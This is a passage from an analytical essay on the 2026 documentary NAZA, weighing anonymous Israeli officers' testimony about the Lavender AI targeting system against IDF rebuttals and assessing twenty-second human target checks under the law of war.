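Abraham returned to Israeli targeting in *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary he directed with the Israeli filmmaker Rachel Szor. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize two days later. The Guardian produced it with James Wilson.

The directors interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, always at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers who took part in the war from behind screens, Abraham and Szor write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026). The interviewees sit in darkness. The filmmakers also digitally altered the soldiers' appearance and voices, according to the American public radio review *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (WBOI, 2026).

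Only a few of the 24 interviewees, and perhaps only one, speak about Lavender. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, written after a press screening in Tel Aviv, points out that they cover very different subjects. One describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives, another soldiers burning homes in Gaza, and another Israeli efforts to block Palestinian diplomacy.

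### What the film adds about Lavender

At least one interviewee describes Lavender by name, according to The Times of Israel. This person says the system identifies Hamas members by how they use their mobile phones, with a 15 per cent margin of error. It attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members, the interviewee says, and "certainly" recommended targeting thousands of Palestinians who did not belong to the group.

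The figure of 70,000 counts phone numbers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 37,000 people reported in 2024. If those people had an average of 1.6 to 1.9 numbers each, both figures could describe the same list. That seems plausible in a place where people often changed phones. The interviewee could also be describing a different date or a lower threshold.

The 15 per cent figure is harder to reconcile with the 10 per cent found in the army's own sample, because a sample of several hundred people is too large for chance to explain the gap. The interviewee may have been describing another list or using a stricter definition of a Hamas member. Another possibility is that 15 per cent was the highest error rate the army would accept and 10 per cent was the rate it measured. Screen Daily, a film trade magazine, reports that the film describes a 15 per cent error rate as "considered acceptable".

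The interviewee also says that a strike based on Lavender's analysis killed an elderly woman and her family. If Lavender had marked the woman herself, either nobody checked the target's sex or the check failed, because an officer who heard her voice should have stopped the case. But Lavender may have marked a man in her family, and an officer could then have done the check B. described without preventing her death. The Times of Israel says that the film gives no date, location or second source for the strike.

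Abraham told Screen Daily that the issue was "not the things that happened as a mistake" but the civilians who were knowingly killed. The film therefore concentrates on the families who died beside the army's targets, whether or not an officer had identified the right man.

### Whether B. has a second witness

The Times of Israel's description of the Lavender testimony mentions neither a sex check nor the time spent on each person. In an early review for the Israeli news site Ynet, the reviewer writes that Lavender's developers speak in the film and that its human operators only carry out orders from the computer. This is closer to B.'s description of himself as a stamp, but it is the reviewer's summary and doesn't include how long the operators' work took.

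On this evidence, the film repeats the broader 2024 allegation that people added little to the machine's choices, but it offers no second witness to support B.'s account of twenty-second approvals. It does seem to add testimony from someone who built the system. A developer would probably know more than B. about how often Lavender was wrong, but less about what officers did with each name.

Another officer in the film describes listening to people at home. According to the directors, he knew of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives, with a television on or a baby crying, and he then gave clearance to bomb them. He heard far more than he needed to tell a man from a woman. But he seems to be describing the period just before a strike, when the officers were checking who was in the house, and the directors don't say whether he also checked that the target was a militant.

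These 24 people may include some of the six officers from 2024, so the two groups may total fewer than thirty witnesses. Abraham interviewed both groups. He and Szor say they conducted the interviews over the three years before September 2026, so they had probably begun filming by April 2024.

The directors also say that they published some of the film's testimonies almost immediately in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. In a statement carried by Outlook India's *NAZA Trailer* (2026), they date many of these revelations to the months after 7 October. The Lavender investigation fits that description, so some of its six sources may well appear in the film. The two groups together contain between 24 people, if all six appear, and 30, if none do.

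Two of the filmed accounts resemble ones Abraham reported in 2024. One of his sources then had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, and another had worked with the team that trained Lavender. The officer in the film who gave clearance in hundreds of cases and the apparent developer could be the same two people, but several officers could have had similar jobs. Abraham and Szor have not said which of the 24 sources Abraham had quoted before, perhaps because that would make them easier to identify.

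### Who has checked the witnesses

The army first responded to the film on 11 September, before seeing it. It said that nobody could verify the interviewees' identities, "including whether they served in the IDF", what they did there or whether they took part in the events they described. The army also said that some claims about strategy were beyond the knowledge of "junior-level soldiers". The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims* quotes the statement.

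The filmmakers say they verified their sources' identities and the cases those sources described, and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). The directors told Screen Daily that they had checked every allegation "multiple times with multiple individuals".

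On 1 October, the Guardian said that over three years it and its partners had interviewed more than 100 sources familiar with the army's systems, including senior commanders involved in authorising strikes. ABC Color's *El equipo de 'NAZA' habló con más de 100 fuentes* (2026), a report in a Paraguayan newspaper, quotes the claim in Spanish. The Guardian also said that the team had used leaked classified documents, verified specific strikes in detail and consulted confidential sources who don't appear on camera.

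A leaked order can confirm a limit on civilian deaths, and neighbours can confirm that a bomb hit a particular house, but neither shows how long an officer spent on one name. The Guardian's statement doesn't connect any document or source to a particular claim, so it supports the general reliability of the reporting more than any single figure.

Viewers can't see much of this checking. The Times of Israel says that the film gives no age, pseudonym or military role for most speakers, and that the altered voices sometimes make it hard to tell them apart. Viewers therefore can't easily tell whether several people support a claim or one person repeats it. Abraham's 2024 article handled this better, because it identified most of the officers by letter and gave the number of sources for some claims.

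The Times of Israel also found problems in the subtitles. A soldier says that "Ahmad and his entire family" are at home, but the subtitles say they are about to die. In another scene, a speaker refers loosely to an approval of "like, 500 for a single person", which the subtitles turn into a definite statement that the army once approved killing 500 people for one target. Both changes make the testimony sound more damning.

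The criticism that the IDF had no chance to reply is also fair. The IDF says that the filmmakers never put their allegations to it before release and refused to give it a copy afterwards. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency noted that the Guardian's statement didn't say whether the filmmakers had asked for a detailed response. The omission matters less for the claims about Lavender, since the army had already answered Abraham and the Guardian in 2024. A reply to a new allegation, such as the strike on the elderly woman's family, might have supplied a date or shown that the interviewee was mistaken.

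In *The Real “NAZA”*, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the filmmakers of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and of offering no proof that Israeli intelligence made cases at the International Criminal Court disappear. She writes for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel advocacy group. Neither accusation concerns Lavender, but selective editing would be a reason to treat the film's other interviews with more caution.

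The army's reply also has weaknesses. The army based its ten-page response of 1 October on public material and the account of a representative who had attended a screening in Bologna. It also changed its argument about the witnesses. In early September it said that it couldn't tell whether they had served, but on 24 September an unnamed military official said that all of them had worked in the first stage of targeting. The official could hardly know this without knowing who they were. By October the army said only that they "usually" or "generally" described the early stages, a claim it could base on the testimony itself.

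### Whether intelligence officers see only the beginning

i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) gives the official's full argument. The official divided targeting into seven stages and said that an analyst at the start may see a high estimate of civilian deaths and wrongly assume the army went ahead on that basis. The table lists the stages and their content as the official described them, and the last column adds an assessment of whether each stage would test B.'s decision.

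| Stage | What happens | Would it test whether the man is a militant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence analysis | Analysts gather and compare intelligence | Yes |
| 2. Verification | A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate a target | Yes |
| 3. Operational planning | Other staff choose the munitions, the timing and the desired effect | No |
| 4. Legal review | Lawyers assess the plan and may return it | Only if they examine the evidence about him |
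| 5. Command decision | A commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage | Only if the commander questions the identification |
| 6. Real-time assessment | Staff check further surveillance or intelligence before the strike | Possibly |
| 7. Post-strike review | A separate unit assesses the result | Possibly, but too late to save him |

This objection answers some of the film's claims well. One interviewee says that the army approved a strike that it expected to kill about 500 civilians. The IDF says that it "never planned, approved or carried out" such a strike or anything close to it. An intelligence officer might have seen a preliminary estimate of 500 and never learned that planners had chosen a smaller bomb, or that a commander had rejected the plan. To show that the army approved the strike, the film would need a witness to the approval or a document recording it.

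The objection is much weaker against B's account. He spent his twenty seconds on target identification, which belongs to the first two stages. Jewish News' *IDF accuses ‘NAZA’ Gaza documentary of ‘distorting facts’ over civilian deaths* reports the army's complaint that the accounts largely covered the early stages of identifying potential targets. An officer who worked in those stages is a better witness to how identification was done than a commander who approved strikes three stages later.

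B. never said whether he was the first-stage analyst or the verifying officer. He sounds more like the verifying officer, who designates targets, because he said a marked man could be bombed subject to the collateral damage examination. If he was, the twenty seconds he spent on each target were the verification.

The official's argument is stronger against the claim that the sex check was the *only* check. B. could know how long he took without knowing everything a colleague in another room did. Abraham does not say how many "sources" he had for this wider claim, and if all of them were first-stage analysts, they might have missed a proper review in the second stage.

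Even so, the official's own examples of later corrections are a narrower target, a different weapon, different timing and updated evacuation data. These can all reduce the number of bystanders killed, but none involves rechecking the man's identity, so none would reveal that Lavender had marked the wrong man.

The seventh stage also complicates the officers' 2024 claim that the army had stopped checking whether its strikes on junior operatives had killed them. The IDF now says that several units tracked results and reviewed hundreds of incidents, and that the intelligence staff in the film don't appear to belong to those units. An officer could have stopped receiving reports while another unit kept writing them. But if those reports never reached the people identifying targets, they could not learn from their mistakes.

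The Guardian rejected the army's description of the witnesses on the day the army published its response. It said the 24 were not just "junior-ranking officers involved only in the early stages" but included people who had worked in intelligence, operations and "the final authorization process". The Jewish Telegraphic Agency pointed out that the army's latest response hadn't called all 24 junior. The Guardian may also have been answering the earlier remark about junior-level soldiers.

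In an opinion piece for The Jewish Chronicle on 6 November, the commentator Mark Zlochin argued that this reply was inadequate because a list of jobs spread across 24 people doesn't show who made which allegation. The film might include someone who authorised strikes, but take its most dramatic claim about an authorisation from someone else who had only heard about it. He also wrote that 100 other sources don't turn hearsay into first-hand testimony. He is right on both points, and the Guardian could answer much of this criticism by stating, for each major claim, whether the speaker took part in the decision.

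Zlochin's test favours B., however, because he was describing his own work. He may have exaggerated or misremembered, but he wasn't repeating what somebody else had told him.

Zlochin also cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who published a detailed rebuttal of the film based on his experience of strike discussions during the war. Miron gave his account under his own name, and he is a useful witness to how commanders weighed civilian harm, but he may not know how officers had identified the people under discussion. If an intelligence officer can't testify to what happened in the strike discussions, the same standard rules out Miron's testimony about B.'s target room unless he also worked there.

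Zlochin also says that the film seems to present the army's practices in the first weeks of the war as the way it worked throughout, although Abraham's own 2024 article had said otherwise. A viewer who turned to B.'s testimony after seeing the film could easily assume that officers were still approving names in twenty seconds in 2026, but nothing B. said supports that.

### What anonymity costs

Readers can't look up an anonymous officer's service record or ask former colleagues whether he did the job he describes. He also risks less by exaggerating, since nobody can publicly embarrass him for his mistakes. In B.'s case, Abraham and his editors risk their own reputations instead. They know who he is, but they also have an interest in the story being true.

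Anonymity also makes it hard for readers to tell whether accounts are independent. If three officers each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong about something, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125. If all three are repeating what one colleague told them, the chance is still one in five. Readers see three sources in both cases, but an editor who knows the sources can ask how each one learned the information. Using the same letters for the same people in the 2024 article and the film would have helped readers see which accounts came from the same person.

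Anonymous testimony can gain credibility when outsiders later confirm parts of it. The New York Times did this for the 2024 accounts of civilian deaths the army deemed acceptable, but not for the claim that approvals took twenty seconds. RUSI concluded in 2024 that outsiders couldn't fully judge the reported claims without full access to the army's systems, and this applies to the army's denials as well.

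The army also uses anonymous witnesses. The official who described the seven stages did so anonymously, and the public can't check that person's knowledge of the targeting rooms any more than it can check B.'s. The IDF does stand behind its formal statements as an institution, but it can still repeat a mistaken internal report in good faith.

### Why the officers want to stay hidden

Abraham and Szor say that every soldier in the film agreed to speak only anonymously, for fear that Israel might retaliate. The officers have another reason that the directors don't give, which is that someone who says he cleared the bombing of hundreds of occupied homes could be describing his own crimes. WBOI reports that the anonymity has angered supporters of Israel, who say it discredits the testimony, and supporters of the Palestinians, who say it shields war criminals.

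The IDF first said that soldiers, including the interviewees, must report possible violations they witness so that it can consider investigating. For an officer in the film, reporting would mean giving his name to the institution he had accused, and perhaps admitting his own part. The IDF later said it was willing to examine credible allegations, but complained that the filmmakers had supplied no dates, locations or other details. Such details would help investigators, but could also help the IDF work out who had been on duty and who had talked.

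So far the public threats have mostly been aimed at the directors. The day after the award, Culture Minister Miki Zohar accused them of treason and vowed to have their Israeli citizenship revoked. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu made a similar threat, WBOI reports. Ynet considered Zohar's legal options limited because Israel has revoked citizenship in only a few cases, mainly over terrorism or serious security threats, and never, as far as is known, over a film. The film also had no state funding for Zohar to withdraw.

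Zohar also said he would ask for an examination of where the film's material came from, according to the Polish radio station RMF24's report *By zabić jednego, pozwolono umrzeć 500 osobom. Ten film wstrząsnął światem*. This could be more dangerous for the sources than the threats to the directors' citizenship. The Guardian says the team used leaked classified documents, and a leak investigation would look for the people who leaked them.

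Israeli military leaders and politicians have called the film a "blood libel" and considered legal action, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ producer slams Israeli response to film as ‘authoritarian,’ defends its content*. The Guardian promised to defend the film and its team against any attempt at censorship. More than a thousand Israeli filmmakers and another 1,500 from abroad signed a petition supporting the directors, RMF24 reports.

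These threats came after the interviews, so they can't explain why the officers asked for anonymity, but they do make the officers' fear look reasonable. They also leave the dispute unresolved, because the army won't credit the accounts without names and details, while its reaction and the ministers' give the witnesses good reason to withhold them.

Nevertheless, cinemas in more than 50 territories had sold over 1.6 million tickets to the film by early December, according to ABC Audio's *'NAZA' sets global streaming release for free on 'The Guardian'* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *NAZA vanaf maandag gratis wereldwijd online te zien* reports that the Guardian postponed an online release planned for November because of the long cinema run. The Guardian then announced a free worldwide release for 7 December 2026, with subtitles in more than 20 languages. This would let Hebrew speakers who had not seen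 the film at a press screening or in a cinema compare the soldiers' words with the translation.

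## Whether a seconds-long check meets the law of war

The law of war sets no minimum time for checking a target. A soldier who recognises an enemy uniform may lawfully shoot a second later. B.'s twenty-second checks raise a legal problem because he says he learned so little from them. Whether they were unlawful depends on what others in the army had already found out about each target.

### Distinction, doubt and verification

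Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules. Under the most basic rule, distinction, an army may attack combatants but not civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Members of Hamas's military wing don't fit neatly into these categories because they don't belong to a state's army. Israel treats them as lawful targets for as long as they are members, even at home. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, puts more weight on direct participation, which depends on a person's specific acts and their context. On that approach, even a correct rating wouldn't be enough to show that someone is a lawful target, because it estimates how likely he is to be a member and doesn't measure what he has done.

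Under Article 50(1), an army that is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, cites this rule in its criticism of Lavender, though it accepts that the system is not an autonomous weapon because people decide on the strikes.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. If doubt remains after that, they must presume that the person is a civilian. An officer who has no doubt only because he never looked for information has not complied with the duty to verify.

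### Which rules bind Israel

Israel has not joined the Protocol, so these rules bind it only where they are also customary international law, meaning general practice that states accept as law. Distinction is clearly customary law. The International Court of Justice has called it a cardinal principle, and Israel's Supreme Court accepted the rule on direct participation as custom in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which Andersin cites. The judgment also required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity before an attack, and careful verification in cases of doubt.

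Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify targets is probably also part of customary international law, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The IDF's own procedure similarly requires analysts to check each target against the legal definitions.

Israel's position on Article 50(1) is less clear. A duty to verify carefully when in doubt is weaker than a presumption that the person is a civilian, because an army could verify carefully, remain unsure and still attack. But the difference matters little if nobody opened the man's file, because attacking him would also fall short of the Supreme Court's standard.

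### What "feasible" requires

The usual definition of "feasible" is practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this as weighing the number of civilians a further check would spare against its burdens, which may be slower operations, more staff or militants who escape. Such weighing is unusual in the law of war. An army can cite these burdens as a reason for leaving out a particular check, but not as an excuse for deliberately attacking civilians.

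On this reading, a high error rate makes it harder to justify refusing a longer check. Suppose an officer spends five more minutes on each name, so that he checks twelve an hour, and catches a third of the people the system marked wrongly. If one name in ten is wrong, he will find a wrongly marked person every two and a half hours. If one in a hundred is wrong, it will take him twenty-five hours. The five minutes and the one-third are invented, and he would also reject some real militants. Still, it seems an army with hundreds of intelligence staff could spare a few hours of an officer's time to save a person, and perhaps a family.

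Wolf argues that measuring the system's error rate is itself a precaution, because nobody can weigh the benefit of further checks without knowing it. The army's manual review of a sample therefore counts in its favour. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it. The officers say the army did test Lavender, but then used the result as a reason to check less.

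What is feasible also depends on circumstances. Cox, the former military lawyer who disputed Elliott's article, called legal review of every file a best practice when feasible, and wrote that trained commanders can judge whether a strike is lawful without a lawyer beside them. His view is a fair warning against inventing fixed requirements, but he did not defend a twenty-second check by an intelligence officer. He also gave good reason to read the file when he recalled that concerns he had raised during reviews had several times averted strikes that would have killed or injured civilians.

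Cox and Elliott also disagreed about urgency. Cox pointed out that soldiers use shorter procedures to estimate civilian harm when a target may escape, and need no formal estimate when defending troops under attack. Elliott replied that Israel had no ground troops in Gaza at the start and that most of the first week's targets could have waited for a full review. The same reasoning applies to identifying a person. A junior operative asleep at home is rarely an immediate threat, and one of Abraham's sources described a seven-hour gap between locating a man at home and bombing the house. An officer could have read a file in that time, although an army that wants to strike thousands of people can't give each one seven hours of staff time.

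An Israeli military official said in 2023 that work which used to take hours "now takes minutes, with a few more minutes for human review". Andersin quotes this to describe how analysts review targets. The remark doesn't mention Lavender and predates the war, but it suggests that the army once considered a few minutes of human review practical.

### If the rating and the sex check were everything

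According to the officers, the evidence against a junior operative was a rating above the threshold and a male voice. Wolf calls the characteristics behind such a rating "proxy features" because they indicate membership but don't themselves make someone a lawful target. A uniform is also a proxy, and it works well in a conventional war because hardly anyone but soldiers wears one. Changing phones often is far weaker evidence because civilians do it too, but Wolf accepts that many weak signs can add up to strong evidence.

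Wolf treats the sex check as an additional feature that a human applies after the software has finished. It counts as a precaution because it removes some errors. But the duty is to do everything feasible, so one easy check doesn't satisfy it if other easy checks would catch more errors, such as listening for another minute when an officer already had a recording open.

Andersin reports an argument that an army with facial recognition may have to use it when it would help confirm a target's identity. By the same reasoning, an army that already held a man's employment record would have to check it if that took only a few minutes. Andersin also notes that facial recognition can identify someone but can't show whether the law allows an attack on him. A voice check that establishes only the target's sex shows even less, because it doesn't identify him.

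Andersin concludes that the review B. described would raise serious legal concerns even if it happened only occasionally, because it checked the person's sex and not his legal status. Andersin urges armies to slow down, but acknowledges that it "remains unclear how much time" they must spend. That uncertainty makes it hard to say whether five minutes would be enough. It helps B.'s unit much less, because by his account the review did not address the legal question at all.

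In their 2026 paper *Automating civilian harm*, Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender violated the law of war systematically and gravely. Woodcock argues that the system produced so many targets so quickly that people had too little time to verify them, and that officers who overtrust a machine may formally approve its output without really scrutinizing it. Rehak adds that nobody outside the army knows exactly how the system calculates its scores or how officers chose the threshold, and he doubts that the method can separate civilians from lawful targets.

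Their most persuasive argument is about the threshold. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold. A man could then have become a target overnight without anyone learning anything new about him. An army may lower a threshold because it is missing too many real militants, and Wolf's weighing exercise allows for that. A shortage of targets is a much worse reason, because it has nothing to do with whether the people just below the old threshold were militants.

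Woodcock and Rehak's legal conclusion depends on published testimony, and B.'s testimony alone does not show that violations were systematic. The New York Times found that checks varied between units. Violations were systematic if the army approved Lavender's lists without individual examination as a matter of policy, but if particular units checked targets inadequately, there may have been many violations that were not systematic.

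Elliott calls it "reckless and undeniably criminal" to kill someone solely because of a crude model's output. "Reckless" seems right, but breaching the duty to verify isn't enough to make an officer a war criminal, because a prosecutor would also have to prove what the officer knew and intended. Cox's objection to unnamed sources is reasonable here, since a court would need better evidence than a magazine article, but it is no reason to doubt that the conduct would be unlawful if it happened as described.

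### The argument from human dignity

Agenjo's *Lavender Unveiled*, published in April 2024 on the international law blog Opinio Juris, deliberately leaves the usual law-of-war analysis to others and argues that Lavender violates human dignity in two ways. The system turns 2.3 million people into numerical probabilities, and it denies them a deliberative process in which a human being considers their circumstances and could still decide differently. Agenjo compares this with life sentences that allow no release, which courts have found incompatible with dignity because they give up on the person.

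Unlike an argument about mistakes, the dignity objection would apply even if every person on the list were a militant. This makes it weak as an account of existing law, which allows soldiers in ordinary battles to kill enemy fighters whose individual circumstances they know nothing about. If dignity required deliberation about each fighter, much of ordinary warfare would be unlawful.

Agenjo's argument is stronger when someone's status is unknown. He may be a civilian, and his main protection against being killed by mistake is a person who considers the evidence and other explanations for it. In such cases, though, the argument leads to much the same conclusion as the duty to verify. If, as the IDF says, an analyst studies each person, only the objection to reducing people to numbers remains.

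### If the rating only started an examination

In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt of West Point says the army describes a human-controlled process in which the output is "but a starting point". Schmitt also notes, in a passage Wolf quotes, that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually more slowly and less thoroughly.

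If the army worked this way, the rating itself was not much of a legal problem. Armies have long followed up unreliable leads. An informant may name a neighbour out of a grudge, and an army can still investigate the neighbour as long as it doesn't bomb him on the informant's word alone.

Human Rights Watch objects that rating a whole population creates a presumption that people are military targets, whereas the law presumes that they are civilians. It compares this with predictive policing, which treats people as suspects before anyone has accused them of a crime. The comparison is a good argument about privacy and surveillance, but its force under Article 50(1) depends on how the army uses the ratings. An army that uses a high rating as a reason to investigate has not yet treated the person as a target. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that it could not document how far the army combined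 these tools with other intelligence, and it warns of a risk of violations without claiming to have proved one.

An examination that is proper on paper can still fail in practice if analysts defer to Lavender's rating, a danger Andersin also raises. The examination the IDF describes satisfies the law only if analysts were free to conclude that Lavender was wrong.

An army that checks its targets adequately can kill a civilian by mistake without breaking the rules on verification, because the law judges an attack by what the people responsible knew or could reasonably have found out. Andersin oversimplifies in writing that if the army attacked everyone Lavender marked, the 3,700 people marked in error would have been "unlawfully targeted". A careful check might have missed some of these errors, and those attacks could have been lawful even though the victims were civilians. By the officers'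 account, the army mostly cannot use this excuse, because nobody had tried to find the errors.

### When a short final look could be enough

The best legal defence of B.'s twenty-second check is that he was giving a second approval to work an analyst had already finished, which the Protocol would not require him to repeat. The two versions of events differ on almost every fact this defence depends on.

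| What the defence needs | The IDF's version | The officers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had examined this particular man | An analyst examines every target | Staff checked a sample, then the army accepted the lists |
| There was evidence besides the rating | The analyst must use other information | Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence |
| The evidence was up to date | The army regularly updates the data | Phones often passed to other people |
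| The approving officer could refuse | An authorised officer must approve each identification | Officers treated the marking more or less as an order |
| The army found the same man it had identified | Staff may check new intelligence before a strike | Nobody checked who was in the house |

The first row is the most important, because checking a sample doesn't verify the people outside it. If the reviewers checked between 300 and 900 of the 37,000 people on the list, they covered between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent of it. The army learned from the sample how reliable Lavender was in general, but for everyone else on the list, the officer's twenty-second check was the only individual one.

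Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover every stage of targeting, since otherwise an army could lawfully undo careful work with careless identification. He gives the example of an army that studies a factory thoroughly, correctly concludes that it is a military target and then bombs from so high up that the pilots hit a similar civilian factory. NATO made this kind of mistake during the Kosovo war when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after confusing it with another building.

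The equivalent in Gaza would be a correctly identified militant who gives his phone to his brother. The brother would have passed B.'s check. Under Wolf's reading, the army would still be at fault for failing to take a feasible step to confirm who was now carrying the phone, even if an analyst had done an hour of good work.

The approving officer also needs to know the case. Elliott quotes Todd Huntley, an experienced US military lawyer, who says a legal adviser can't properly understand a strike if they join the process moments before it. His point would also apply to an intelligence officer in B.'s position. Twenty seconds might be enough for someone who had followed a file for a week and only needed to check whether anything had changed.

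The same check could therefore have been lawful for some men on the list but not others. B.'s unit made fuller checks while Lavender was still only an aid, so a man it examined then might have needed only a brief confirmation later. If a man first appeared on the list after the army stopped requiring those checks, B. would have had no earlier examination to confirm.

### A 90 per cent average and one man's file

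Officers reportedly went ahead despite doubts about a particular man because Lavender was right often enough, but the Protocol gives no percentage above which there is no longer doubt. Wolf asks what probability would be enough to treat someone as a target, but doesn't propose a figure.

A list's average accuracy can't replace verification of each man on it. Suppose the army has 100 names and knows that 90 are militants, but not which 90, so each man has a 90 per cent chance of being one. Suppose also that an officer could identify five of the ten civilians by reading the men's files. Removing those five would raise the chance for each remaining man to almost 95 per cent. Without opening the files, the officer could still truthfully say that every man on the list is 90 per cent likely to be a militant, even a man whose file shows that he drives an ambulance, though he could have resolved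 his doubt about that man in minutes.

Five civilians would still be on the list after the officer had read every file. A very strict reading of the rule on doubt would forbid attacking any of the ninety-five, and would probably make it impossible to fight an armed group that doesn't wear uniforms. Informants and human analysts also make mistakes, usually at an unmeasured rate. It would be odd if an army lost the right to attack because it had measured its errors, while an army that relied on rumours and didn't count its errors could keep attacking.

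The army can't claim that it had no reason to doubt a name on a list with a known error rate, but that error rate doesn't make every attack unlawful.
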